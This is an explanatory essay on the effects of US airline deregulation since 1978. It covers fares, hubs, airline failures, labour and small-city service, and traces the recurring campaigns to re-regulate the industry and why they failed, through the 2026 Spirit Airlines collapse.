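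With both corrections, Richards's starting point and Morrison and Winston's allowance for efficiency, fares in 1988 were about 8 percent lower than they would have been under the CAB. For 2005, correcting for the ceiling alone lowers the 30 percent figure to about 18 percent. These results are close to the range of 10 to 18 percent that Econlib gives as the best estimates, worth $5 billion to $10 billion a year around 1990. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for deregulation, quotes Morrison and Winston as finding a larger reduction in 2000, with fares 22 percent lower than they would have been under regulation.

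It is hardest to judge how much credit deregulation deserves for fuller planes. It deserves none if the CAB would have got airlines to fill 80 percent of their seats anyway, but that seems unlikely, because higher fares had led airlines to add flights, which left more seats empty. Borenstein and Rose attribute much of the increase to the freedom to compete on price. Richards instead stresses that airlines switched to smaller aircraft, which are easier to fill. His figures imply that the average flight carried about 97 people in 1983 and 106 in 2004, so smaller planes account for roughly three-fifths of the rise in the share of seats filled, and extra passengers for the rest.

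All these estimates also assume that regulation would have stayed as it was in the 1970s. Nobody can test whether the CAB would instead have adopted the incentive schemes that electricity regulators later used, or given in to the airlines more often.

### Which travellers gained

Travellers gained more from better schedules than from lower fares, according to estimates by Winston quoted in Bailey's 1992 article *Confronting the Paradoxes*. In 1990 dollars, they gained $8.5 billion a year from more frequent flights and $6.5 billion from lower fares. They lost $3.0 billion a year from restrictions on cheap tickets and $1.0 billion from longer journeys. Economists had expected little change in schedules, since the CAB's system had already produced too many flights.

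The extra flights came from the switch to hubs. Once the large airlines could choose their own routes, nearly all of them switched from flying city to city to bringing passengers from many places into one airport to change planes. Few economists had predicted this switch. An airline that connects a hub with 20 other cities can sell trips between 210 pairs of cities, 20 that start or end at the hub and 190 that pass through it. Adding one more city adds 21 pairs. A plane from a small city to the hub can fill up with people going to 20 different places, so the airline can afford to run it several times a day.

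Hardly anyone had predicted how widely fares would vary on a single flight. In 1977 American Airlines introduced "Super Saver" tickets, which passengers had to buy at least two weeks ahead and use for a trip of a week or more. Airlines soon found that requiring a Saturday night away was nearly as effective as these rules at keeping business travellers from buying the cheap tickets, and it annoyed holidaymakers less. They then built computer systems to forecast demand for every flight and set how many seats to sell at each price. American estimated in the early 1990s that its system added about $500 million a year, or 5 percent, to its revenue. According to Bailey's 1992 article, the airline had some 540,000 published fares before it tried to simplify them.

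Borenstein and Rose measure the spread of fares on a route by dividing the standard deviation by the average. This ratio more than doubled between 1979 and 2001, when it reached 0.72. On a route with an average fare of $200, that means a standard deviation of $144. The spread later narrowed. In 2011 the average fare was 26 percent below the formula rate, but nearly a third of economy passengers still paid more than the formula rate.

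The typical winner was someone who booked a long-distance holiday flight early. People who flew short distances at short notice often paid more than they would have under CAB fares, though many of them were business travellers and got more flights to choose from. Part of the rise in short-distance fares came from ending a subsidy, because the CAB had deliberately set those fares too low and long-distance fares too high.

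Most passengers put up with more crowding and less legroom. Airlines that offered more comfort at a higher price mostly failed to attract enough customers, so people seem to have disliked crowding less than paying to avoid it. The share of flights that were cancelled, diverted or more than 15 minutes late also rose, from about 20 percent in 1988 to 27 percent in 2000. Borenstein and Rose blame governments for much of this, because airports and air traffic control did not keep up with the traffic. They find no sign that competition made flying less safe, which had been the opponents' most alarming prediction.

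### The new airlines mostly failed

By 1984, 47 new airlines had joined the 23 or so that had flown jets under regulation. Many had much lower costs than the old airlines, and some, above all People Express, became famous for cheap tickets. Between 1984 and 1987, 48 airlines, old and new, closed or were sold. Of the airlines that began interstate service by 1984, seven were still flying in 1990. The only two that lasted into the 2010s were Southwest, which already flew within Texas before 1978, and America West, which took over US Airways and its name. A second wave of 18 independent airlines started between 1993 and 1995, and only two of them were still flying in 2012.

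Part of the case for deregulation was a theory called contestability, which holds that the threat of a new competitor is enough to keep prices down, even on the many routes with room for only one or two airlines. An airline can move a plane to another route overnight, so if the only airline on a route charged too much, a rival could in theory fly in, undercut it, and leave again at little cost. But several studies in the 1980s found that fares depended heavily on how many airlines were actually flying a route, which the reformers had not expected.

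One of the young reformers who had come to Washington with Kahn bought into a Los Angeles company that became an airline called Air America, which failed. The reformer later described in The American Prospect the obstacles new airlines faced. A newcomer could move its planes easily but needed landing slots, which the government had given free to the existing airlines at the busiest airports. A well-timed pair at Chicago O'Hare cost a newcomer as much as $5 million. The old airlines also held long leases on the gates. American and United owned the main computer systems that travel agents used, and for some years those systems listed rivals' flights several screens down. Agents earned bonuses for sending customers to the big airlines, and frequent-flyer points gave business travellers another reason to stay with an airline that had many routes.

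Pricing computers let the old airlines fight newcomers at little cost. Suppose a newcomer sells every seat for $99. An incumbent with 150 seats on its plane could match that price on 40 seats and go on charging business travellers $300 for the rest. Most people choose the airline they know when the fares are the same. By losing a little money on 40 seats, the incumbent takes away the passengers the newcomer needs to survive.

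Mergers removed much of the remaining competition. The Department of Transportation had authority over airline mergers from 1984 to 1988 and approved every one proposed, sometimes against the Justice Department's advice. Northwest bought Republic, its direct competitor at both Minneapolis and Detroit, and TWA bought Ozark, with which it shared a hub in St. Louis. The American Prospect article calls the results "disastrous" but acknowledges that the industry might have become concentrated anyway, given the advantages of size.

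The effect on travellers was smaller than the number of disappearing airlines suggests, because the remaining airlines competed with one another on more routes. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and summing the squares, so that a monopoly scores 1 and two equal firms score 0.5. Borenstein and Rose calculate that the average route's score fell from about 0.55 in 1980 to 0.41 in 1986. It rose again after the mergers, but was still only about 0.46 in 2008–2011.

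### Some of the old airlines failed too

Braniff, Eastern and Pan American together had close to a quarter of the market in 1977. Braniff failed first, in 1982. According to Bailey's 1992 article, Braniff's chief executive, Harding Lawrence, thought that the government would soon reverse deregulation and that the airline would keep any routes it had started by then. So he opened many routes at once, with little marketing or staff training, and the airline ran out of cash.

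Pan American bought National Airlines to get the domestic network it lacked, but could not combine the two workforces or run domestic flights on time. It lost more than $2 billion in its last decade. It stayed in business by selling its New York headquarters, its hotels and its routes to Tokyo and London, until it had little left to sell. Eastern had a history of bitter labour disputes and poor aircraft choices. Both airlines closed in the early 1990s.

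American, by contrast, retired its older jets, cut its staff from 41,000 to 36,000 and moved most of its traffic through Dallas. Its market share rose from 12.6 percent in 1977 to 20.4 percent at the start of 1992, partly through acquisitions. Bailey concludes that competition was punishing bad management, as it should. That conclusion is fair for Braniff, but it doesn't explain why nearly the whole industry did so badly.

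Dempsey counts more than 170 airline bankruptcies after 1978, whereas no major airline had gone bankrupt under the CAB. The industry's average profit margin was 2.8 percent from 1955 to 1977 and 0.5 percent over the next ten years. By the end of 1991 the industry had lost more money than it had made since records began. Yet Morrison and Winston (1986), in *The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation*, estimated that the reform had raised airlines' earnings by $2.5 billion a year and benefited travellers by another $6 billion a year.

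Both can be right because they answer different questions. Dempsey compares profits before and after 1978, which has the same flaw as comparing fares before and after. Morrison and Winston ask how airlines would have done under regulation in the same years, with the same recession and fuel prices. Their book predates the much larger losses of the 1990s and 2000s. The clean record before 1978 is also a little misleading, since the CAB rescued weak airlines by giving them profitable routes or finding a stronger airline to buy them.

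Borenstein and Rose think the losses have ordinary causes, namely that demand for flights swings widely while wages and schedules change slowly. A simple model with these features produced swings in profit nearly as large as the real ones. Shareholders in the old airlines did badly, but Borenstein and Rose also note that investors kept putting money into the industry, and that airlines complained far more often about too much investment than about too little.

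### Southwest and the hubs

Southwest avoided most of the problems that ruined the other newcomers. It controlled its costs closely, expanded slowly, and for a long time stayed away from airports that a big airline dominated. In 2005 it reported its 33rd profitable year in a row, although Dempsey points out that by then it owed its profit to having bought fuel in advance at low prices. In 2007 its shares were worth $10.5 billion, close to the value of American and United combined.

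Other low-cost carriers eventually established themselves. Bailey reports that low-cost carriers had a few percent of the market in 1980, about 10 percent in 1995 and nearly 30 percent in 2007. Most of this growth came long after Congress passed the Act, so for roughly the first fifteen years the firms with the most to lose from re-regulation were small and often close to failure.

Southwest lowered fares even on routes it did not fly. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson studied routes where Southwest already served both cities but did not fly between them. It could easily start doing so, and the airlines already flying those routes knew it. According to Bailey's summary, this threat lowered fares by about 60 percent as much as actual entry would. If Southwest's entry would cut a $200 fare by $50, the threat alone would cut it by about $30.

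Contestability theory had predicted roughly this for all airlines, but it seems to have happened mainly with Southwest. Its rivals had good reason to take the threat seriously, because Southwest's costs were low enough for it to survive a price war and it had a record of staying on the routes it entered. Fares on its own routes also suggest that low costs mattered more than the number of competitors. Richards looked at routes on which Southwest or American was the largest airline in the spring of 2006. Southwest carried about 90 percent of the passengers on its routes, and American carried about 69 percent on its own. But on trips of 1,001 to 1,500 miles, Southwest's average fare was $144 and American's was $211.

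Passengers at hubs paid the most. Where one airline had at least half of an airport's traffic, fares were typically about 20 percent higher than for similar trips elsewhere. Some researchers argue that this is only because hubs attract more business travellers, who buy expensive tickets. Borenstein and Rose reply that serving business travellers doesn't cost enough extra to explain the gap, and that charging people more because they have less choice is what market power means. They acknowledge that people who live near a hub get many more flights than their city could otherwise support, which may make up for some or all of the higher fares.

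The premium shrank as low-cost carriers grew. *U.S. Domestic Airline Pricing, 1995-2004* (Borenstein 2005) found that real fares fell by more than 20 percent over those years and that the gap between cheap and expensive airports narrowed considerably, though fares stayed high at a few dominated airports.

### Workers

Airline employees lost, but slowly and unevenly. The estimate that regulation had raised wages by 10 to 15 percent comes from studies of pay after 1978, and later studies found that the loss grew over time. Unions could still win high pay in good years. Dempsey cites a contract from the 1990s boom that paid United's senior pilots $300,000 a year.

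The largest cuts in labour costs came after 2001. Borenstein and Rose estimate that demand fell by 26 percent between 2000 and 2002. The industry's real labour costs fell by only 2 percent in that period, then by 28 percent over the next four years, even though demand was recovering. The 28 percent reflects both lower pay and fewer jobs, so it overstates the pay cut for those who stayed. Northwest had already trained 1,900 replacements when its mechanics went on strike in 2005, and many strikers permanently lost their jobs to people on much lower wages.

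Bankruptcy made these cuts possible. United, US Airways, Delta and Northwest all filed for bankruptcy in the early 2000s. United's case lasted more than three years and was the largest and longest in the industry's history, according to the economists Berry and Jia. Bailey notes that airlines used bankruptcy to break labour contracts and pass pension costs to the government. Federal pension insurance pays only up to a limit, so employees who had earned larger pensions could lose part of them.

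How much of this was due to deregulation is uncertain, because the attacks and the recession would have hurt regulated airlines too. But the CAB had usually let airlines raise fares when their costs went up, which protected wages at travellers' expense. After 1978, an airline that raised fares to pay its pilots risked losing passengers to Southwest.

### Small cities

Service to small places grew on average, although the airlines' trade association had warned Kennedy that hundreds of routes would disappear. Bailey reported in a 1992 article that weekly flights increased by 35 to 45 percent at small cities and rural communities and by 60 to 70 percent at large and medium-sized cities. Many of the new flights went to a hub. Nonstop flights between two small airports became rarer, so a passenger might have more departures to choose from but have to change planes. When a bankrupt airline cut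 back, others usually replaced the lost service, and Borenstein and Rose found no measurable loss of service at small airports.

An average increase can hide towns that lost all their flights, and it does not mean that airlines would have served every small town without a subsidy. Congress had promised a federal subsidy for ten years, but politicians kept renewing it, and it was still running more than thirty years later. Small-city travellers also tended to pay more on short trips. In 2005 the average fare for a trip of up to 250 miles was a third above the formula rate, while the average fare for a cross-country trip was little more than half of that rate.

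## Who has tried to bring airline regulation back?

People have called for re-regulation in nearly every airline slump since 1978. Re-regulation here means restoring government control of fares, routes or entry, not adding safety rules or passenger rights. Those calling for it have included union leaders, committee chairmen in Congress, law professors and a former head of American Airlines. No bill to give a federal agency the CAB's old powers seems to have passed either chamber. Airlines in trouble have more often asked for money, and they received large amounts in 2001 and 2020.

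### The first losses

The trunk carriers made record operating profits in 1978, then lost $230 million in 1980 and $544 million in 1981. Time's *Reregulation is the cry as fares continue to slide*, an undated article from the early 1980s, reported that eight of the top airlines had lost $824 million in a single year.

Kahn answered the critics in December 1982. He mainly blamed the big airlines' losses on the recession and a doubling of fuel prices, and pointed out that they had suffered similar losses in 1974–75, when regulation was at its tightest. He also argued that much of what they lost had gone to other airlines. The local service carriers made operating profits of $160 million in 1980 and $177 million in 1981. Those profits offset about 70 percent of the big airlines' losses in 1980 but only a third in 1981, which weakened this part of his argument.

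Kahn conceded that deregulation had made business harder for the trunk airlines. Local service carriers, which used to hand their long-distance passengers over to the trunks, now flew them the whole way. Eastern, which had mostly flown north and south, started flying coast to coast. New low-cost airlines entered the market, and no regulator could stop the price wars. The reform was meant to give travellers most of this competition.

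Congress had a scheduled chance to keep the CAB but let it close on time. It also asked its auditing office, GAO, to monitor the industry. GAO's *The Changing Airline Industry* (1983) attributed the setbacks of 1980–81 to the recession, fuel costs and an air traffic controllers' strike. The leaders of the House committee responsible for aviation later asked for an update, and GAO's *Deregulation* reported that competition was making airlines more efficient and more responsive to customers.

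### Safety and delays

By 1987 the airlines were profitable again, and the complaints had shifted to safety, delays and mergers. Senator Ernest Hollings, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that economic pressure had "eroded the margin of safety" and that nobody should rule out bringing regulation back. Two Eastern pilots told his committee that the airline had pressured them to fly unsafe planes, one with a broken navigation system and the other with a faulty hydraulic pump. Eastern denied this and accused the pilots' union of scare tactics, but it had been fined $9.5 million for safety violations the year before.

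A Los Angeles Times editorial on the hearings, *No Compromise on Airline Safety*, warned that regulation would return if airlines put profits before safety, but acknowledged that there was "no consensus in or out of Congress" for controlling fares and routes. The safety argument weakened when later research did not support it. On delays, the Department of Transportation settled for public disclosure, requiring large airlines to report how often they were on time, starting in 1987.

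### The 1993 commission

Some large airlines wanted fewer competitors. Dempsey recounts that in early 1992, executives at United, American and Delta urged the Department of Transportation to revoke the certificates of bankrupt airlines because they no longer met the legal standard of financial fitness. This would have removed many cheap seats from the market. The department let the bankrupt airlines keep flying. Had it agreed to the request, United and Delta could have lost their own certificates when they later went bankrupt.

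Congress created a National Commission to Ensure a Strong Competitive Airline Industry in response to three years of airline losses totaling about $10 billion. Kahn reviewed its 1993 report in *Change, Challenge and Competition*. He noted with some surprise that the only airline executives with a vote were the head of Southwest and an official of Federal Express, two companies that had done well under open competition.

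John Peterpaul of the machinists' union was also a member. He wrote in a dissent that the country might not be able to have both "hyper-competitive carriers and healthy carriers", and complained that his colleagues had avoided the question. Kahn thought the question was fair. He admitted that airlines were more prone to destructive competition than he had predicted, but replied that only harm to customers could justify restricting competition, for example if airlines skimped on safety in ways that passengers could not detect.

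Kahn was less sympathetic about wages. Average pay and benefits per airline employee rose 74 percent between 1979 and 1992, while consumer prices rose 93 percent. He considered this real cut of about 10 percent too small to deserve public concern.

The majority proposed modernising air traffic control, cutting the industry's taxes and letting foreigners own up to 49 percent of an airline's voting shares. As a concession to the minority, it also proposed a committee appointed by the president to monitor airlines' finances and warn the Secretary of Transportation when an airline posed "risks to the public or to the industry". The Secretary could then review that airline's business plans.

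John Robson, the former CAB chairman, also dissented, but from the opposite side to Peterpaul. He called this committee a possible "Trojan Horse" for re-regulation, and Kahn agreed. For example, if a new airline planned to charge $79 on a route where the established airline charged $200, the committee could warn that the plan endangered the industry. If the new airline went ahead, the department could declare it financially unfit and revoke its licence. The CAB had used much the same test of harm to existing airlines, and this version would not have required a new law.

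That danger never materialised. The airlines did get some of the tax relief they wanted, including a two-year exemption from a new federal tax on transport fuel.

### Small airlines ask for protection

In the late 1990s, low-fare start-ups complained that large airlines were flooding their routes with cheap seats to drive them out. The Department of Transportation proposed guidelines to prevent this in 1998. Robson, writing in the magazine *Regulation* (1998), objected that the guidelines could limit how many seats an airline offered on a route and stop it from cutting fares below a certain level. He also counted a dozen proposals in Congress, some for substantial regulation, and reported that the Speaker of the House expected some kind of airline law to pass that year.

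The guidelines targeted attacks on new competitors, whereas the CAB had kept new competitors out. Kahn took both predation and the dangers of reregulation seriously. The contents page of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-936* lists "signs of predation" and "problems with reregulation" among the topics of his May 1998 testimony. The Transportation Department abandoned the guidelines in January 2001. The Justice Department sued American Airlines, accusing it of driving small rivals out of Dallas, and lost.

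This episode complicates the idea that new firms defend a reform. The start-ups could not have existed without free entry, but they would have welcomed government control of their rivals' fares.

### Aid after September 2001

Eleven days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush signed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The law let the Secretary of Transportation require airlines that took the cash to keep serving the places they had served before the attacks. It did not control fares or keep anyone out of the market.

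A board of officials from the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the Department of Transportation decided who got the guarantees. It approved America West and US Airways in return for rights to buy shares in them. In December 2002 it refused United's request for a $1.8 billion guarantee because it considered the airline's business plan financially unsound, and United filed for bankruptcy five days later. United applied again while in bankruptcy, and the board refused for the last time in June 2004. By then it thought United could probably borrow the money privately, which United did before leaving bankruptcy in 2006.

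The next demand for re-regulation came after United and US Airways went bankrupt and ended their pension plans. This cost the federal pension insurer nearly $10 billion and employees and retirees more than $5 billion. The House Appropriations Committee told GAO to study whether re-regulation would prevent more pension defaults.

GAO concluded in a 2006 study that re-regulation would not save the pensions and would probably reverse much of what travellers had gained. The median fare had fallen almost 40 percent since 1980 after inflation, though GAO acknowledged that deregulation was not the only possible cause. GAO blamed the defaults on cheaper competitors, poor management and weak rules on how much companies must put into their pension funds, and recommended fixing those rules for every industry. Congress gave airlines more time to fund their pensions and did not re-regulate fares.

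### Crandall and Oberstar

Robert Crandall, who ran American Airlines until 1998, was still saying in January of that year that "the market is almost always wiser" than even an enlightened government, according to the blog Future of Capitalism (2009). Ten years later, with fuel prices soaring, he told an aviation club in New York that full deregulation could not work. Travel Weekly's *American's former chief calls for limited reregulation* reports that he wanted a government role in pricing, a ban on airline strikes and binding arbitration of labour disputes. He also called for stricter standards for new airlines, but he didn't want the whole CAB system back.

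Crandall's most specific idea was to make airlines price a connecting ticket as the sum of the fares for each flight. Suppose the flights into and out of a hub cost $150 each, and the airline sells the combined trip for $200 to compete with a nonstop flight at $250. Under Crandall's rule, the combined trip would cost $300, and more people would choose the nonstop. Crandall wanted this result because he considered nonstop flights more efficient. But the rule would have raised fares for people in small cities, who often have no nonstop flight.

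Michael Levine, who had helped Kahn dismantle the CAB and later worked as an airline executive, replied in a speech the next month. Crandall's side had argued that competition pushes prices too low to cover an airline's fixed costs. Levine answered that nearly every industry has fixed costs, so the argument would justify regulating nearly all of them.

The most explicit threat came in June 2010, when United and Continental wanted to merge. James Oberstar, who chaired the House transportation committee, and Jerry Costello, who chaired its aviation subcommittee, said they would put re-regulation before Congress if the Justice Department approved the deal. The Washington Times (2010) reports that their law would have controlled prices and restored an agency like the CAB to decide which companies could enter the market. Oberstar had voted for deregulation in 1978, but according to the Press Herald,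 he said that mergers like this were not what he had voted for. He also told reporters that House colleagues kept asking him when they were going to re-regulate the airlines.

Oberstar and Costello were in a position to move such a bill, but they were using it as a threat to stop a merger. The Justice Department cleared the merger anyway that August, Oberstar lost his seat in November, and no such law followed.

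### The pandemic and Spirit

When the pandemic emptied planes in 2020, Congress paid much of the industry's wage bill. Passenger airlines received about $54 billion in payroll aid over three rounds, and Congress also offered them loans. In return, they could not force layoffs or cut pay rates while the aid lasted. They also had to suspend dividends and share buybacks and accept limits on executive pay.

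The law also let the Secretary of Transportation require airlines that took the money to keep serving the places they had served before March 2020. This is the closest the country has come to nationwide route requirements since 1978. But the minimums were low, often one flight a day or less, and the department granted exemptions. Airlines could still set their own fares, new airlines could still enter the market, and the Secretary's power expired in March 2022.

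In April 2026 President Trump suggested rescuing Spirit Airlines, which was close to failure. The plan was for $500 million, and *So long, Spirit Airlines. Should the government have saved you?* reports that it would have given the government a 90 percent stake. Fortune (2026) notes that Washington had never designed a bailout for a single airline, and reports that within a week of Trump's suggestion Frontier and Avelo were asking for $2.5 billion to cover their fuel costs. The Spirit plan failed, and the airline closed in May.

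A House subcommittee held a hearing on airline competition and regulation in June. In *Congress to hold hearing on US airline competition, regulation*, Shepardson (2026) expected Republicans to attack the previous administration's merger policy and Democrats to attack the weakening of passenger protections. The House Judiciary Committee's announcement, *The 30,000 Foot View* (2026), listed three witnesses: the head of the airlines' trade association, a researcher from a law and economics centre, and a lawyer.

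If anyone in Congress introduced a bill in 2025 or 2026 to control fares or routes, it has attracted little attention. The proposals that made the news were narrower:

- A House bill would make airlines seat children under 13 with their families at no extra cost, as Paoletto (2026), in *New bill would ban airlines from charging families to sit together*, reports.
- Virginia's two senators want fewer flights at Reagan National Airport for safety reasons, according to Vasile (2026), in *New Bill Would Scale Back Traffic at DCA*.
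- The airlines' own trade association said it would support a ban on using personal information to set prices, as Maharishi (2026), in *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, reports.

Meanwhile, the administration was loosening the rules. In July it proposed repealing a 2011 requirement that airlines prominently advertise the full price of a ticket, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Repeal Obama's Airfare Transparency Rule* (Maharishi, 2026).

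### The case for treating airlines as a utility

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, made the best-known recent case for re-regulation in his 2023 book *Why Flying Is Miserable*. He returned to it after Spirit closed, arguing in *How to Think About Spirit's Failure* (2026) that if airlines can survive only by constantly merging or getting bailed out, the industry is more like a public utility than a competitive market.

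Dempsey provides much of the economics behind this view. A flight costs nearly the same whether it is full or empty, and an airline can't store unsold seats, so it will sell spare ones for very little. Dempsey quotes Kahn's own 1971 textbook, which says that destructive competition is possible in an industry with high fixed costs, long periods of excess capacity and many sellers. He also draws on the Chicago economist Lester Telser, who argued that the airline market has an "empty core", meaning that some group of airlines and customers can always do better by making a different deal, so no division of the business is stable.

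Suppose it costs $10,000 to fly a 100-seat plane on a route, and 150 people would each pay up to $150 to travel. Two airlines that split the passengers evenly break even at a fare of about $133. But either could cut its fare to $120, fill its plane and make $2,000, leaving the other with 50 passengers and a loss. If the other airline matches the cut, both lose $1,000. If it leaves the route instead, the remaining airline can charge $150 and make $5,000 a flight, which gives another airline a reason to enter.

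The market in this example is unstable because it has too many passengers for one plane and too few to fill two. On a route with 1,050 passengers and eleven planes, the break-even fare is about $105, compared with $100 for a full plane, so airlines gain much less by undercutting one another. The problem returns in a recession, when airlines have the same number of planes but fewer passengers.

Dempsey's best evidence is a comparison of two slumps. In 1974 fuel costs rose 89 percent, yet the industry earned 2.1 percent of revenue and lost only 1.8 percent in 1975. In 1990 fuel costs rose 29 percent, and the industry lost 5.1 percent that year, 2.6 percent the next and 6.1 percent in 1992. Kahn's comparison with 1974–75 was reasonable when he made it, since the worst loss of the early 1980s was 2.5 percent, but it does not hold for the 1990s.

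Kahn blamed the later losses on debt. By his account, mergers and takeovers paid for with borrowed money added about $2 billion a year to the industry's debt payments, which would explain 60 percent of its losses from 1990 to 1992. He preferred to measure the return on all invested capital, including what lenders earned. Even by that measure, airlines did worse after deregulation, averaging 4.15 percent a year from 1979 to 1992, compared with 6.3 percent from 1965 to 1977. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the public should be concerned about those lower returns.

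Sitaraman emphasises bailouts because they make airlines' financial trouble the public's problem. The record is mixed. Taxpayers paid heavily in 2001 and 2020, after shocks that would have hurt regulated airlines too, and the federal pension insurer covered pensions after several bankruptcies. But the government refused to rescue United and let Spirit close.

### Small cities and the price of protecting them

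Sitaraman's other main argument is about places losing air service. In Buck and Sitaraman's interview, *Why Flying is Miserable and Why It Doesn't Have to Be*, he says that 74 cities have lost service from at least one of the big airlines since the pandemic began, and that some, such as Dubuque and Toledo, have no major airline left. A 2012 article in Washington Monthly made a similar case for larger cities. Flights at Cincinnati had fallen by two-thirds since 2004, and the fruit company Chiquita was moving its headquarters to Charlotte because of the cuts. US Airways had reduced its daily flights at Pittsburgh from 542 to 68.

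These losses did real damage, but many of the lost flights existed because of deregulation. Memphis, another of the magazine's examples, became a Northwest hub only in 1986. The CAB did not always protect small places either. Robson points out that in its last decade it let airlines abandon routes to many small and medium-sized communities. He also cites a 1996 GAO study of 87 small and medium-sized markets, which found both lower fares and better service than before deregulation in 65 of them, but not in the other 22.

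Sitaraman also says there is less competition now than under regulation. That may be true of national market shares after the mergers of the past two decades, but GAO found that the average route had more effective competitors in 2005 (3.5) than in 1980 (2.2).

He discusses four remedies: nationalisation, a regulated monopoly, a government-owned airline that competes with private ones, and "regulated competition". The blog View from the Wing accuses him of wanting a single airline run by the government. In the interview he says he doesn't expect this, and presents the first three remedies mainly as a way to think about the problem. He thinks regulated competition is much more likely, and describes it as a system like today's that addresses the worst problems.

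Bringing back only part of the old regulation is hard, and Sitaraman's own account of the old system explains why. Suppose an airline must carry 1,000 people to small towns at a loss of $90 each, and covers the loss by charging 9,000 people on a busy route $10 more than their flights cost. A newcomer that doesn't have to serve small towns can charge $9 less on the busy route and take the passengers. The government therefore has to keep newcomers out or fund the small-town flights another way. GAO preferred direct subsidies, like those that small communities already get.

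Mystal (2025) attacks the 1978 Act in *Who Gave Away the Skies to the Airlines?*, relying on Sitaraman's book for the history, but agrees with the reformers that the major airlines had captured the CAB and used it against small competitors. Restricting entry again would require a new agency, and the established airlines, including some of the same companies, would try to control it.

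## Why was airline regulation never restored?

The big airlines had good reason to want an agency like the CAB back, and the money to lobby for one. Yet when they were in trouble, they mostly asked the federal government for cash, loan guarantees or tax relief, and sometimes for action against particular rivals. There is little sign that they ever jointly asked Congress for fixed fares and closed routes.

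Michael Levine, who had helped Kahn dismantle the CAB's controls, tried to explain this in *Why Weren't the Airlines Reregulated?* (2006). By his account, 25 years of competition had hurt airlines, unions and suppliers and greatly benefited travellers, who had no organisation to represent them. The economic theory of regulation implies that the losers should have lobbied for protection and got it. Levine argues that the industry had become too divided to undo a law that the public liked. Regulation had made the airlines alike, so they wanted the same things from government, but competition allowed many kinds of airline and many strategies, which helped some firms and harmed others.

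The CAB did much to make the airlines alike. They charged the same fares and all depended on the Board's certificates. John Robson, the former CAB chairman, recalled in *Regulation* that airline executives put great energy into mastering the regulatory process. Under regulation, every airline wanted a general fare increase when fuel prices rose. After 1978, a strong airline could hope to keep its fares down through a similar rise and wait for a weaker rival to fail.

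### What a minimum fare would do

Take a route that two airlines share, each carrying 100,000 passengers a year at an average fare of $120. Congress is considering a minimum fare of $150, which would cut the number of travellers from 200,000 to 150,000. The table shows what happens if the airlines have the same costs and if they don't. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Cost per passenger | Profit at $120 | Passengers at $150 | Profit at $150 |
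|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same costs: each airline | $110 | $1.0 million | 75,000 | $3.0 million |
| Different costs: high-cost airline | $140 | −$2.0 million | 120,000 | $1.2 million |
| Different costs: low-cost airline | $90 | $3.0 million | 30,000 | $1.8 million |

With a $150 minimum fare, two airlines with the same costs would both triple their profits, so both would pay for lobbyists. If their costs differed, they would take opposite sides. The low-cost airline now keeps half of the passengers by undercutting its rival whenever it has seats to fill. The minimum would prevent that, and the example assumes that four in five travellers would then choose the rival, which has more flights and a better frequent-flyer scheme.

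That assumption matters as much as the difference in costs. At $150 the low-cost airline makes $60 on each passenger, so it needs only 50,000 passengers to match its present profit. If it expected to keep more than that, it would want the minimum fare too. So Levine's argument works best for airlines whose main attraction is their price, because a cheap airline that people also liked for other reasons might keep enough passengers to gain from charging more.

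The high-cost airline gains $3.2 million from the minimum fare and its rival loses $1.2 million, so in principle the first could pay the second for its support and still come out ahead. The CAB used to arrange roughly similar bargains by giving profitable new routes to airlines that were losing money elsewhere. After it closed, Congress would have had to write the compensation into a bill, for dozens of airlines whose costs and plans kept changing. The end of the CAB and the division of the industry probably each made the other a greater obstacle to restoring regulation.

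Levine's account needs amending, because the airlines' interests had begun to diverge before competition could change them much. Regulation had made their fares and methods similar but had given them very different routes. By 1975, United wanted new routes, while Delta and Eastern wanted to keep theirs closed to competitors. In 1980 and 1981, the trunk carriers lost money while the local service carriers made healthy profits, so by then a return to the old rules would have hurt one group of established airlines.

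Later the main division was between old and new airlines. Bailey, citing Levine's work, wrote around 2008 that the industry "no longer speaks with one voice". By then seven major airlines remained, and managers from low-cost airlines ran two of them, Southwest and US Airways. As recently as January 2025, ITIF objected to grouping Southwest with American, Delta and United as the "Big Four", because those three send passengers through hubs while Southwest mostly flies them from point to point.

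### Breaking up the old arrangement

The political scientist Eric Patashnik asked a broader question than Levine did, which was why some reforms for the general public last and others don't. His book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compared airline deregulation with reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, welfare, government purchasing and pollution control. He concluded that lasting reforms "destroy an existing policy subsystem and reconfigure the political dynamic". A policy subsystem is the set of officials, legislators and lobby groups that together run policy in one field.

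Steven Kelman, who led the reform of federal purchasing in the 1990s, summarises the airline case in *How to sustain reforms* (2008). Deregulation abolished the CAB, which had defended the old system. It bankrupted the airlines that had benefited most from regulation and brought in new ones. It also led airlines to invest in route networks suited to open competition.

In Levine's account, disagreement among the airlines is enough to explain why regulation never returned. Patashnik adds that their investments gave some of the old airlines their own reasons to keep the reform. An airline that had built a hub needed to add and drop cities quickly, and under the CAB each change could take years of hearings. The people who knew how to win those hearings had also become less useful to an airline than the people who could run its pricing computers.

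But a hub can also make an airline want protection. The 1938 Act let airlines keep the routes they were already flying. If a new law did the same, an airline with a hub would keep its network, while newcomers would have to prove that the public needed them. The big airlines might have liked that. In 1992, United, American and Delta tried to reduce competition without giving up any freedom themselves, by urging the government to revoke the certificates of bankrupt airlines. Their investments gave them much less reason to resist controls on other airlines' routes than on their own.

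Patashnik's account also has a problem with timing. Pan American and Eastern were still flying throughout the 1980s. Low-cost carriers had only about a tenth of the market in 1995, and most of the first newcomers had failed by then. If the reform survived because competition had eliminated its opponents and created supporters, it should have been in danger for at least its first decade. More than eleven years after the Act, Kahn was still asking in an article how likely deregulation was to continue through the 1990s. Something else must have protected the reform in the early years, and the split among the established airlines is one candidate.

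### Why farmers got their subsidies back

In 1996 Congress ended subsidies for major crops and gave farmers more freedom to choose what to plant. In 2002 it restored the price subsidies. People often use the farm law to show what airline deregulation got right, because economists had criticised both farm and airline policy and both reforms took something away from a well-organised industry.

Landy and Levin's *Creating Competitive Markets* (2007) draws on Patashnik's research to explain the difference between airline and farm reform. Congress abolished the CAB but left the Department of Agriculture and its alliances with farm groups in place. Competition eliminated Pan American and Eastern, which had political power but competed poorly, while farmers remained ready to ask for help whenever crop prices fell.

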